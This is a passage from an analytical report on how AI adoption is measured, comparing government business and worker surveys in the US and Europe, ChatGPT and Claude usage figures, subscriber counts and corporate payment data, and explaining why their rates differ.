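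The Bureau separately asked what workers do with generative AI. The most common use was writing and editing, at 85%, followed by searching for information or technical help at 50% and analysing documents at 47%. About two thirds of the firms used it for three or fewer kinds of task.

Workers used AI for some task in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function. So in at least 5% of firms, employees used AI for work even though the firm did not report using it in any function. Some other firms used AI in a function without any worker using it for tasks, perhaps through software that sorts incoming orders overnight. The headline BTOS rate misses much of the informal use, which is how many people first try AI.

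There was little sign of AI replacing workers. Two thirds of firms using AI said it only helped people with their tasks. Among those that had replaced some tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. The Bureau has also asked twice how AI affected a business's total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Two years later, when adoption was much higher, the figures were slightly lower, at 2.3% and 2.0% according to Tabarrok.

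One result suggests that AI's effect on jobs could change as firms use it more deeply. Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report cutting jobs because of AI if they used it in more functions or had invested more in changing their operations. After accounting for both factors, they found no significant link between job cuts and workers' use of AI for individual tasks. This resembles the history of electric motors, which had their largest effects after owners redesigned their factories. The result is only a correlation, though, and firms already planning to shrink may have invested in AI as part of the plan. The same problem affects the finding that firms using AI more widely also perform better, because successful firms have more money to spend on new technology.

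### How well businesses predict their own use

BTOS also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. If they predict this well, their answers offer an early view of adoption. Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels tested this in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates American GDP. For each period, they compared the share of businesses expecting to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later.

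Businesses at first overestimated how quickly they would adopt AI. In the third quarter of 2023, their answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% over six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. Adoption then briefly outpaced expectations. By the last quarter of 2025, expectations were close to actual adoption. Just over 20% of businesses expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026.

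The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that businesses' expectations were within two percentage points of actual use on average across the whole period. That average can make the early predictions look better than they were. The 2023 forecast missed by only about half a percentage point, but use started at 3.7% and grew little more than half as much as businesses had predicted. Because of the change of wording, predictions made before November 2025 about the months after it also can't be compared fairly with actual use.

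Highfill and Samuels think businesses may be learning to judge where AI is useful to them, but say they need more years of data to confirm it. The newest figures are a reason for caution, because businesses have underestimated their future AI use since late 2025, after overestimating it in 2023. In the surveys between December 2025 and May 2026, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI six months later. By early October, 24.6% were using it. Businesses in finance and professional services had already underestimated their growth in AI use in the spring.

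Accurate totals can also hide many mistakes by individual businesses. If 100 firms wrongly expect to start using AI and another 100 start without having expected to, the errors cancel and the national forecast is still right. Six months is also too short to distinguish a slow-diffusion forecast from a fast scenario. A business can predict fairly well whether it will buy a chatbot subscription within six months, but its answer is little evidence of what AI will be able to do in 2028.

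Highfill and Samuels also looked at whether early adopters got what they wanted from AI. They compared the reasons businesses gave in a 2019 survey for using AI between 2016 and 2018 with later data on each industry's output and costs. Industries where more firms wanted to expand their range of goods or services later had relatively faster productivity growth. Where firms wanted to automate work, labour's contribution to growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount. These findings are weak evidence about what firms adopting AI today will achieve, because they concern AI from before ChatGPT and cover whole industries in which most firms did not use it.

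### Official surveys in Europe

Some European governments report much higher rates of AI use by businesses than the United States does. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. Rates across the EU ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to the Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Several national statistical offices have since published results for 2026, all showing large increases.

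| Country | 2025 | 2026 | Rise in log-odds over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 38% | 55% | 0.7 |
| Norway | about 30% | nearly 50% | about 0.8 |
| Germany | 26% | 37% | 0.5 |
| Portugal | 11.5% | 19.6% | 0.6 |
| Latvia | 12.2% | 18.5% | 0.5 |
| United States (BTOS, November 2025 to October 2026) | 17.3% | 24.6% | 0.5 |

The European figures come from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), Digi.no's *KI brukes i nesten alle hjem og i fem av ti bedrifter*, Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), Executive Digest's *Número de empresas que usam inteligência artificial sobe para 19,6% em 2026* (2026) and Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). The log-odds again assume a ceiling of 100%, and the American figure is an annual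 rate.

The surveys measure AI use differently, so their results don't show that German businesses are 50% more likely to use AI than American ones. The European offices count a business if it uses at least one of several AI technologies, such as software that analyses text, generates images or turns speech into writing. A specific list can remind people of tools they don't think of as AI. BTOS has one general question, which covers only the last two weeks, so a business that uses AI once a quarter would usually answer no.

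Europe's exclusion of businesses with fewer than 10 employees explains much less of the gap. American businesses with one to four employees use AI about as often as those with 10 to 49, so applying the same cutoff would raise the US rate by only a point or two. Eurostat's figures also leave out the financial sector, according to *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026). Finance is one of the heaviest users of AI in America, so including it would probably raise the European rates slightly and widen the gap.

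Differences within the European statistics are more trustworthy, because Eurostat harmonises them across countries. Small differences in how each country runs its survey could not explain a gap as wide as the one between Denmark and Romania. The gap between large and small firms is also real and can be wider than in the United States. In Latvia, 62.9% of large businesses used AI in 2026, compared with 15.3% of small ones.

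Growth within one country is also fairly safe to compare if the survey question stays the same. The national rates in the table differ by a factor of three, but the yearly rises in log-odds all lie between about 0.5 and 0.8. Growth has also accelerated in Norway and the EU. In Norway, adoption rose by nearly 20 points in the latest year, after rising by around 10 points a year between 2023 and 2025. In the EU as a whole, log-odds rose by about 0.2 a year from 2021 to 2024 and by nearly 0.5 in 2025. Rapid growth in the share of firms using AI is therefore not unique to the American survey.

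The definition used in a survey can also change the measured level of adoption. Eurobarometer, the European Commission's polling programme, found in October 2026 that 42% of small and medium-sized EU companies used AI or "algorithmic management", which covers digital systems that help managers with tasks such as scheduling staff. Some of these systems contain no AI. According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), most of the companies using these tools described their use as limited and experimental, and high costs and a shortage of skills were holding back wider use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles like skill shortages to last, but high costs could disappear more quickly if prices fall.

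Few official surveys measure how much a business relies on AI. One exception is Britain's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), which covers the percentage of staff who use AI, how often they use it and how much the business spends on it.

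## What workers and executives report, and why the rates differ

At the end of 2025, about 18% of American firms used AI, about 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, and about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures, which Allen compared in the Federal Reserve note of April 2026, come from separate surveys of businesses, individuals and senior executives. The 78% figure counts every employee of a firm whose executive reported any use of AI, including employees who have never used it themselves.

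### Who answers each survey

The 18% comes from BTOS, the Census Bureau's business survey. The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which Bick, Blandin and Deming also used to compare AI with the PC. Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, runs the RPS online every quarter, and about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 respond each time, for roughly $2 each. Qualtrics's panel has about 15 million members but isn't a random sample of Americans, so Bick and colleagues set targets for characteristics such as age, education and income, and also weighted the answers. Their results come close to government figures for things they didn't target, such as earnings and working from home. Even so, people who fill in online surveys for money may be more likely than others to have tried a chatbot.

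In the second quarter of 2026, 45.2% of workers said they used generative AI for their job, up from 35.1% a year earlier, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

The polling company Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling and surveyed more than 23,000 employees in each of its August 2025 and February 2026 polls. It asks how often they use "artificial intelligence in your role", with answers from "daily" to "never", according to EMARKETER's *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025* (2025). Gallup counts anyone who uses AI at least a few times a year as a user. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 53% of employees met this generous standard in August 2026.

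The Census Bureau also surveys households. In March 2026 it asked workers whether they had used AI for any of 11 listed job tasks, such as writing and coding. About 55% said they had (U.S. Census Bureau, *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026). Listing the tasks may have raised the rate, as in the European business surveys.

The 78% comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), a monthly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Bank staff recruit executives by telephone, check who they are and then send them online questionnaires. About 70% of respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. Respondents are not paid. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) consider this an advantage in *Firm Data on AI*, citing research showing that up to 80% of respondents to paid online surveys of specialised groups can be impostors.

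In November 2025, 1,032 executives answered the SBU's questions about AI. Yotzov and colleagues combined the results with similar surveys in Britain, Germany and Australia, and reported that 69% of firms used AI across the four countries. That headline describes firms, but the American, British and German figures behind it weight each firm by its number of employees. The researchers repeated the survey between May and July 2026 and added Canada, Mexico and South Africa. American firms reported the highest use, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

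Consultancies tend to publish higher rates still. Yotzov and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function. The BTOS rate, which is based on a similar definition, was about 18% at the end of that year. McKinsey's figure covers only the organisations that responded, and those interested in AI have more reason to answer a consultancy's questions about it. For example, if 30% of organisations used AI and were ten times as likely to respond as the rest, 81% of the responses would come from AI users.

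### An invented economy of ten firms

The three rates in Allen's note can all be true at once. Suppose an economy has ten firms and 100 workers.

| Firm | Workers | Does the firm report using AI? | Workers who use AI for their job | Used it last week | Used it every workday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance company | 60 | Yes | 32 | 28 | 9 |
| Architects' practice | 20 | Yes | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Builder | 3 | No | 2 | 2 | 1 |
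| Seven shops and cafés | 17 in total | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole economy | 100 | 2 firms of 10 | 40 | 35 | 12 |

A survey of firms would find that 20% use AI. Weighting each firm by its workforce would raise the rate to 80%, because the insurer and the architects employ 80 of the 100 workers. A survey of workers would find that 40% use AI for their jobs, 35% used it last week and 12% used it every workday.

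Two of the builder's employees use a chatbot to write quotes for customers, and the owner doesn't know. If the owner did know, and the survey asked whether any worker used AI, the share of firms counted as using AI would be 30%. These figures don't measure the share of work that involves AI. If the 35 people who used AI last week each spent six hours with it, and everyone worked 40 hours, AI was involved in about 5% of all work hours.

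Who fills in the form can matter even more. Suppose the insurer's questionnaire goes to an office manager who hasn't heard about the claims department's new software and answers no. The reported share of firms using AI drops from 20% to 10%, but the employment-weighted rate drops from 80% to 20%.

### What the counting rules leave unexplained

Allen thinks the largest differences probably come from which firms are in each sample and whether the survey counts firms or people. That explanation fits the invented economy well, but it explains less than half of the gap between the two real business surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports an employment-weighted BTOS rate of 32% for the same winter, so weighting accounts for only 14 of the 60 points between the surveys' rates of 18% and 78%.

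The SBU's unweighted results suggest the same thing. Of the firms in its sample, 69.4% used AI. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 27% of the sample, compared with 0.9% of all American firms. But if the sample's firms had used AI at the rates BTOS found for firms of their size in autumn 2026, only about 30% would have used it. Those BTOS rates are also almost a year newer than the SBU's, which should have narrowed the gap.

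Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the surveys word their questions. The SBU asks which of seven technologies a business "currently" uses, and the list includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for processing data. BTOS asks one general question about AI use in the previous two weeks. In the SBU, firms that used large language models to generate text employed 54% of the labour force, so almost a third of the 78% comes from firms that reported only other kinds of AI, some of which are much older than ChatGPT.

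The respondents also differ, since a chief executive may know about projects that the person completing a Census form does not. Allen also suggests that executives may now feel pressure to report using AI as a sign of efficiency, while BTOS respondents may think the Bureau is asking only about substantial use. Neither group can easily see AI that a supplier has built into ordinary software. EIG (2026) warns that workers may not know they are using it, which would make the usage they report too low.

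The BTOS and RPS results are harder to reconcile. The Census researchers also asked firms whether their workers used AI for any tasks, and the firms that said yes employed 41% of workers. In the RPS, 41% of workers said they personally used generative AI. Taken literally, these figures imply that nearly every worker at those firms uses AI and almost nobody elsewhere does. The RPS also covers government employees and self-employed people, whom BTOS mostly leaves out, but they are too few to explain the discrepancy. Either many firms don't know that their employees use AI, or the RPS rate is too high.

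There is some evidence for both. The Federal Reserve's household survey found in October 2025 that only one in four workers used generative AI on the job, according to The Washington Times (2026). But in August, Gallup, which recruits its panel at random, found that 45% of employees used AI at least a few times a year. The RPS rate is therefore not unusual among surveys of workers, and unreported use probably explains a good part of the difference between it and BTOS.

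Surveys of workers agree much more closely on AI use in a specific week. In the Census household survey, 55% of workers had used AI, but 30% of those had not used it in the previous week. So about 39% of all workers had used it that week, almost exactly the RPS figure for the second quarter of 2026. About 13% of workers in the Census survey had used AI every day that week, and Gallup found the same share of daily users in February. Most of the disagreement is therefore about occasional users, who add least to the share of the economy's work that involves AI.

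The direction of change is slightly less certain. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows three surveys of AI use at work. The RPS and Gallup's poll show continued growth, but the third, by Hartley and colleagues, recently showed a fall.

### How much workers use AI

Gallup's polls show daily use growing faster than occasional use. Kemp reports the August 2025 figures in *AI Use at Work Rises* and the February 2026 figures in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

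| Share of US employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% |

The share of employees who use AI at all grew by less than a fifth over the year, while the share who use it daily grew by 60%. A small share can grow by a large percentage more easily than a large share can, but the log-odds also rose more for daily use (about 0.5) than for any use (about 0.3). Growth in the top row fell from five points in the first half of the year to three in the second, which alone would suggest that adoption was slowing.

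Daily use is much more common in a few industries. In August 2026 Gallup found that 44% of technology employees used AI every day, nearly three times the national rate. The share was 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and it ranged from 8% to 17% in the other seven industries Gallup tracks.

Daily use is still a poor measure of time spent, since a person who asks a chatbot one question each morning is a daily user. The RPS estimates the share of all work hours that involve generative AI. Respondents who used AI for work in the previous week report whether they did so on one day, several days or every workday, and how long they actively used it on those days. Because the answers come in ranges, Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* calculates the lowest and highest totals that fit them and takes the midpoint. Someone who works 40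 hours over five days and uses AI for one to four hours each day may have used it for 5 to 20 hours, so the estimate is 12.5 hours, or 31% of the working week.

The share of work hours involving AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* At that pace, the share doubles in roughly two and a half years. It would have to grow about fourfold to reach a quarter of work hours, the threshold used earlier for calling AI central to the economy. The ranges make the level uncertain, but using the same method throughout should make the trend more reliable.

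Figures for single industries are much less reliable because they come from few respondents. In administrative and waste services, the share jumped from 1.6% to 8.2% in two quarters, which seems too large to reflect a real change in how people worked.

Yotzov and colleagues found similar levels with a different sample. In December 2025, about 3,000 American employees reported using generative AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week, counting non-users as zero, or about 4.5% of a 40-hour week. Executives across the four countries averaged 1.5 hours, and 28% of them didn't use AI in a typical week. Among British executives, the average rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year.

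The RPS also asks workers who used AI in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, estimates from the answers that AI saved 2.2% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.4% in late 2024. The 2026 figure is about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI. It amounts to about 20 minutes saved for each hour spent using AI.

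People are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken under other conditions, so these estimates could be well off in either direction. Time saved also isn't the same as extra output, because an employee may spend it on checking work more carefully or on a longer break. Around nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years, but American executives expected it to raise productivity by 2.3% over the next three. If an hour of work with AI produces about 25% more than an hour without it, as Narayanan and Kapoor's figures imply, a 2.3% gain would require using AI in roughly another 9% of work hours.

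### Use within jobs and firms

People doing the same job differ widely in their use of AI, which averages don't show. In four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, Bick and colleagues asked almost 14,000 workers for their occupation and showed them ten important tasks from a government database of jobs. Workers marked which tasks they did, and which of those they regularly used AI for. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but at least half used it in only 40% of occupations. Rates were much lower for individual tasks. Fewer than 3% of tasks had a majority of workers using AI for them.

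Bick and colleagues report that AI use ranges from 87% among computer and information research scientists to 5% among animal caretakers. The work of medical secretaries and administrative assistants seems well suited to AI, and one measure predicted that 61% would use it, but only 17% did. The economists point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of what slows diffusion. Special education teachers, however, used AI at about twice the predicted rate, perhaps because they have more freedom to decide how to do their jobs.

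It is harder to find out how many firms have built AI into a process to the point that the work would have to change if the AI stopped working. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond found in December 2025 that firms were giving employees AI tools more often than they were incorporating AI into their operations. *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications* (2026), a Bank of Canada paper, also found widespread personal use but limited use in operations among Canadian firms that month.

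Gallup asks employees whether their organisation has "integrated" AI to improve how it works, and 49% said yes in August 2026. Gallup's page at one point describes this as 49% of organisations, a much stronger claim, because large employers account for so many of the workers. Integration can also mean little more than buying licences. In May 2026, only 14% of employees in organisations that had implemented AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. This comes to about 7% of all employees, and is probably Gallup's closest measure of reorganisation. In the same organisations, 65% of employees said AI had improved their productivity. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* concludes that the benefits are mostly in individual tasks rather than in wider systems of work.

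### Which measures would move first

If firms began to reorganise their work around AI, the share of workers who use it at all might hardly change, because many of those affected would already be users. Daily use and the number of people who use AI for more than four hours a day would probably rise first. The share of work hours involving AI would follow as more teams changed how they worked. Effects on sales per employee would take longer to appear, since firms often have to pay for new systems and training before they gain from them.

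AI agents could change this order. The RPS counts time that people spend "actively using" AI, so an engineer who spends ten minutes giving an agent a job that runs all afternoon would report ten minutes. If agents took over whole tasks, the measured share of hours involving AI could even fall. The question about time saved would capture some of this, but its highest answer is "more than 4" hours a week, so a worker whose agents saved 30 hours would give the same answer as one who saved five. In the Census household survey, which uses a similar question, 15% of those who had used AI in the previous week were already in the top group.

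## User counts, usage logs and payment records

Surveys depend on what people remember and choose to report. AI developers have records of the messages people send to their products, and payment companies can see which businesses buy AI, so neither has to rely on surveys. But each company sees only its own customers, and developers decide which of their figures to publish.

The best known of these figures is ChatGPT's number of weekly users, which OpenAI put at 1.2 billion in autumn 2026. In its usage statistics, OpenAI counts anyone who has sent a message in the past seven days as active, so someone who asks for one recipe a week counts as much as a programmer who works with ChatGPT all day.

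### How fast ChatGPT has grown

ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its launch in November 2022, according to Elfsight, a software vendor. The 100 million it famously reached within two months was an outside estimate of monthly users. OpenAI did not report 100 million weekly users until November 2023, and growth since then looks like this:

| Date | Weekly active users | Growth per month since the previous figure | Users added per month |
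|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | | |
| Late August 2024 | 200 million | 7% | 10 million |
| Early December 2024 | 300 million | 14% | 30 million |
| Late March 2025 | 500 million | 14% | 50 million |
| Early August 2025 | 700 million | 8% | 50 million |
| Early October 2025 | 800 million | 7% | 50 million |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | 2.5% | 20 million |
| End of July 2026 | 1 billion | 2% | 20 million |
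| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 10% | 100 million |
| Early December 2026 | 1.2 billion | 0% | 0 |

All the user counts come from OpenAI. Willison (2024) reports the first two, Search Engine Land reports the third, and The Information reports those for March and August 2025. The later counts appear in WeRSM's *chatgpt hits 800 million weekly active users*, eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026), BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) and Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

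Growth has slowed. From December 2024 to October 2025, weekly users increased by about 10% a month, fast enough to double every seven months. Since then they have increased by about 3% a month, which would double them in two years. The number of users added each month has also fallen, from about 50 million to just under 30 million, so the lower percentage is not just the result of a larger base. OpenAI hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

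Individual rows of the table are less reliable than the trend. OpenAI tends to announce round numbers once it has passed them, so "more than 1 billion" in July could have meant 1.05 billion. The July figure also covered OpenAI's coding agent Codex and a product called ChatGPT Work, according to InternetUA's *Компанія OpenAI повідомила про рекордний рубіж у 1 мільярд активних користувачів* (2026). Differences like these could make growth look too slow before July and too fast after it.

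They also make it risky to predict where growth will stop. A logistic curve drawn through the figures for December 2024, October 2025 and July 2026 levels off at about 1.04 billion users, but OpenAI reported 1.2 billion that September. Replacing the July figure with December's raises the ceiling to just under 1.3 billion, and there is no strong reason to trust that estimate more than the first. About six billion people are online, although more than a billion of them live in China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT.

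Comparisons with Facebook, like those with the PC, depend on the starting date. BNN Bloomberg's report says Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives eight and a half. Both figures are defensible, because Facebook launched for students in 2004, opened to the general public in 2006 and announced a billion users in 2012. ChatGPT was faster from either starting date, and it met a harder standard because its billion were weekly users and Facebook's were monthly.

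### Accounts, people and rival assistants

OpenAI counts accounts and browsers as ChatGPT users, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the weekly figure for October 2025 as more than 800 million "people". According to a footnote in a 2025 OpenAI study, cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, the company identifies logged-in users by their login and everyone else by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser. Someone with separate accounts for home and work counts twice. So does someone who uses ChatGPT without logging in, if they use both a phone and a laptop or delete their cookies midweek.

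Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much this double counting inflates the total. If one person in five appeared twice, 1.2 billion counted users would be a billion people. It is also unclear when OpenAI began including logged-out visitors in its public figures. If it did so partway through the series, some of the growth in the table came from a change in counting, as with the jump in the Census Bureau's survey when the question changed. Radar Digital found no evidence that OpenAI had deliberately manipulated the numbers.

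Estimates for single countries are even less reliable. Search Engine Land puts ChatGPT's American users at 67.7 million, about 20% of the population. Epoch AI multiplied OpenAI's worldwide count by the American share of visits to ChatGPT's website and estimated that 30% of Americans were already using ChatGPT weekly by spring 2025.

ChatGPT's rivals mostly publish monthly user counts, which are always at least as high as weekly ones. If four people each use an assistant once a month, in four different weeks, it has four monthly users but one weekly user. Google reported more than 750 million monthly users for its Gemini app at the end of 2025, and Meta reported a billion for Meta AI in May 2025. Ranking either figure against ChatGPT's weekly count would require knowing how often those people came back. In China, Alibaba's Qwen app passed 100 million monthly users in January 2026. Press reports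 a few weeks earlier gave ByteDance's Doubao 100 million daily users, a much larger audience. Epoch AI cites 160 million daily ChatGPT users in March 2025, about a third of the weekly total at the time.

Meta built Meta AI into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, so a person can become a user by tapping a suggested question in an app they opened for another reason. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had two billion monthly users by July 2025, most of whom had just searched for something. If adoption means deciding to use a technology, many of these people have not adopted AI.

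User counts can miss much of Claude's use, which comes from other companies' software. That software sends requests to Anthropic's models through an API (a connection between programs), and there may be no individual user to count.

ChatGPT's lead may also be narrower than its user count suggests. According to Elfsight, it has about 80% of web traffic to AI chatbots but less than half of mobile use. Muppidi reported in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* that Gemini's share of weekly app downloads rose in late November 2025. Slower growth at ChatGPT matters less for the economy as a whole if the users it would have gained went to Google's Gemini instead. None of these counts can show whether they did, because one person may use several assistants.

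### How many users pay

Paying for a subscription is better evidence that someone values a product than opening it once a week. In February 2026 OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers, about one in eighteen of its weekly users. In December it reported more than 100 million paying subscribers, about one in twelve weekly users.

The two figures behind this apparent doubling cover different groups. Faisal notes that December's total includes business plans and February's does not. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gives a February figure of more than 9 million paying business users, which allows a closer comparison.

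| Date | Paying users | All users | Share who pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 6 million | 110 million | 5.5% |
| December 2024 | 16 million | 350 million | 4.6% |
| April 2025 | 20 million | 500 million | 4.0% |
| February 2026, consumers only | 50 million | 900 million | 5.6% |
| February 2026, with business users | 59 million | 900 million | 6.6% |
| December 2026, with business users | 100 million | 1.2 billion | 8.3% |

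Epoch AI collected the figures in the first three rows from The Information. It concluded from them that the share of users who pay was probably falling, because free users were arriving faster than existing ones were upgrading. That share has since risen. Between February and December 2026, the number of paying users grew by about 70%, while the total audience grew by a third.

The slowdown in ChatGPT's user count coincided with faster growth among its more committed users. Gallup's polls show the same pattern at work, where daily use has grown much faster than occasional use. Subscriber counts are an imperfect measure of commitment, though. OpenAI now sells a cheap plan called Go alongside its standard one, so the average subscriber may be paying less than before. And a firm that buys 1,000 licences adds 1,000 paying users even if half of its staff never log in.

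### What people do with ChatGPT

Usage logs can show what people use AI for without relying on their memory. The largest published study of them is *How People Use ChatGPT*, which the National Bureau of Economic Research released in September 2025. OpenAI's researchers wrote it with the Harvard economist David Deming, who also co-wrote the comparison with the PC. The researchers took a random message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025 and had AI models label each message by topic and purpose, so that no person had to read it.

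Three kinds of request made up more than three quarters of the messages. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, 28.3% of messages were for practical guidance, such as exercise advice or homework help, 28.1% were for writing and 21.3% were for information. Only about 4% were for computer programming.

The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. The total number of messages grew almost sixfold over that year. Work messages more than tripled, from about 213 million a day to 716 million, but personal use grew faster.

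The researchers also separated "asking", where people want information or advice, from "doing", where they want ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or a piece of code. Asking made up 49% of all messages and doing 40%. Doing made up 56% of work messages, and most of it was writing. These shares are a rough guide to how much people delegate, because a request to rewrite a paragraph counts as doing even though the user has already done most of the thinking.

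The study matched some users to their occupations and found that people in computer-related jobs sent 57% of their messages for work, compared with 40% for those in non-professional jobs.

The study excluded OpenAI's business subscriptions, so it almost certainly understates work use. For example, it leaves out a lawyer's work on a ChatGPT account her firm pays for, but may include her use of a personal account to plan a holiday.

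OpenAI's newer statistics, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), also cover only individual plans. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. This fits what Bick and colleagues found among experienced users at work. If people keep using AI more heavily the longer they have it, depth of use would continue to rise for some time even without new users.

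The finding about the number of messages is stronger than the one about variety, because the number of messages can fall as well as rise. OpenAI measured variety by counting how many of 53 kinds of task a user had ever tried, and that total can never fall. Someone who tried six kinds of task in the first month and six more in the second, then went back to asking for recipes, would still have doubled it. The sample consists of accounts created since mid-October 2025, with activity up to the end of May 2026, so only people who joined in the first six or seven weeks had been users for six months. They may not resemble people who joined earlier, and ChatGPT was improving during those months.

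The same statistics show that more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Since July 2023 the number of users has grown by the largest percentage in Africa and Asia and in countries with lower levels of development, partly because they started from a small base. ChatGPT's worldwide total is therefore a poor guide to AI adoption in the American economy. The United States supplied only about 16% of visits to ChatGPT's website in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, and another 100 million users in India and Nigeria would barely change the results of any of the business surveys described earlier.

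### What people delegate to Claude

The *Anthropic Economic Index*, a series of reports that Anthropic began in February 2025, looks more closely at work. The September 2025 report uses a sample of a million conversations from the Claude app and a million exchanges from Anthropic's API, all from August 2025. An AI model matched them to tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves, and judged how far the user had handed the task over.

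In the reports, "automation" means that a person delegates a task with little discussion, and "augmentation" means that the person works through it with Claude. In the app, automation accounted for 49% of conversations in August 2025 and augmentation for 47%. Three months later, augmentation was ahead again, by 52% to 45%. Anthropic had found a clear rise in delegation earlier in 2025, so the reversal shows that a trend across two or three samples may not continue. New features and a different mix of users can both change these shares.

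Automation accounted for 77% of use through the API. This is partly a matter of definition, since a program that sends Claude thousands of invoices to sort is unlikely to need a back-and-forth exchange. Still, the figure is some of the more direct evidence that firms have built AI into a process instead of giving employees a chatbot, a distinction that mattered so much for electric motors. It does not measure how many firms do this or how much of their work it covers.

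Claude's users are less typical of the public than ChatGPT's. In November 2025 about 46% of conversations in the app were for work, 35% were personal and 19% were for coursework. Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, made up more than a third of use in the August sample. Use was also concentrated in rich countries. Per working-age person, Singapore used Claude more than four times as much as the world average, and India about a quarter as much. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that growth is fastest in poorer countries, because use there can grow quickly for years and still be far lower than in rich ones.

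In its January 2026 report on the index, Anthropic found that for 49% of jobs, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the job's tasks at some point. A task counts once it appears often enough in the sample, even if the great majority of people in that job still do it without AI, so the figure does not mean that half of all workers do a quarter of their work with AI. Bick and colleagues' survey of workers found very few tasks for which most people use AI. Both results can be true, because the index mostly shows where people have begun to use AI.

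Neither company can observe what happens after its model answers. An employee may send the drafted report to a client, rewrite it completely or delete it, and the log would look the same. Logs also leave out non-users, so they cannot give the share of an occupation that uses AI. A worker who moves from ChatGPT to Claude appears as a loss in one company's records and growth in the other's. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the results. OpenAI summarizes its own data as "widening and deepening", which is what a company would want investors to hear before selling shares to the public. The figures may still be accurate, but outside researchers can check only what the companies release.

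### Businesses that pay for AI

Ramp, an American provider of corporate cards and bill-payment software, can see which of its customers buy AI and publishes their share as the Ramp AI Index. Using these data, Epoch AI found that almost 40% of American businesses were paying for AI by mid-2025. At about the same time, fewer than 10% told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

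This result is odd because businesses that pay for AI normally use it, while many others use free tools. Among the same firms, the share that pays for AI should therefore be lower than the share that uses it. Part of the gap comes from the Bureau's narrow question. When the Bureau asked about AI use in any business function that November, the rate rose to 17%, still less than half of Ramp's.

Most of the rest probably comes from who Ramp's customers are. They include unusually many technology and finance companies, so Epoch AI weighted each industry by its share of American businesses. But weighting cannot correct for differences within an industry. If 10% of construction firms pay for AI, but those that manage their spending through Ramp's software are three times as likely to do so, the estimate would still count 30% of construction firms as paying after weighting. Epoch AI was wary of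 the figure for this reason, since firms that choose Ramp may be early adopters generally.
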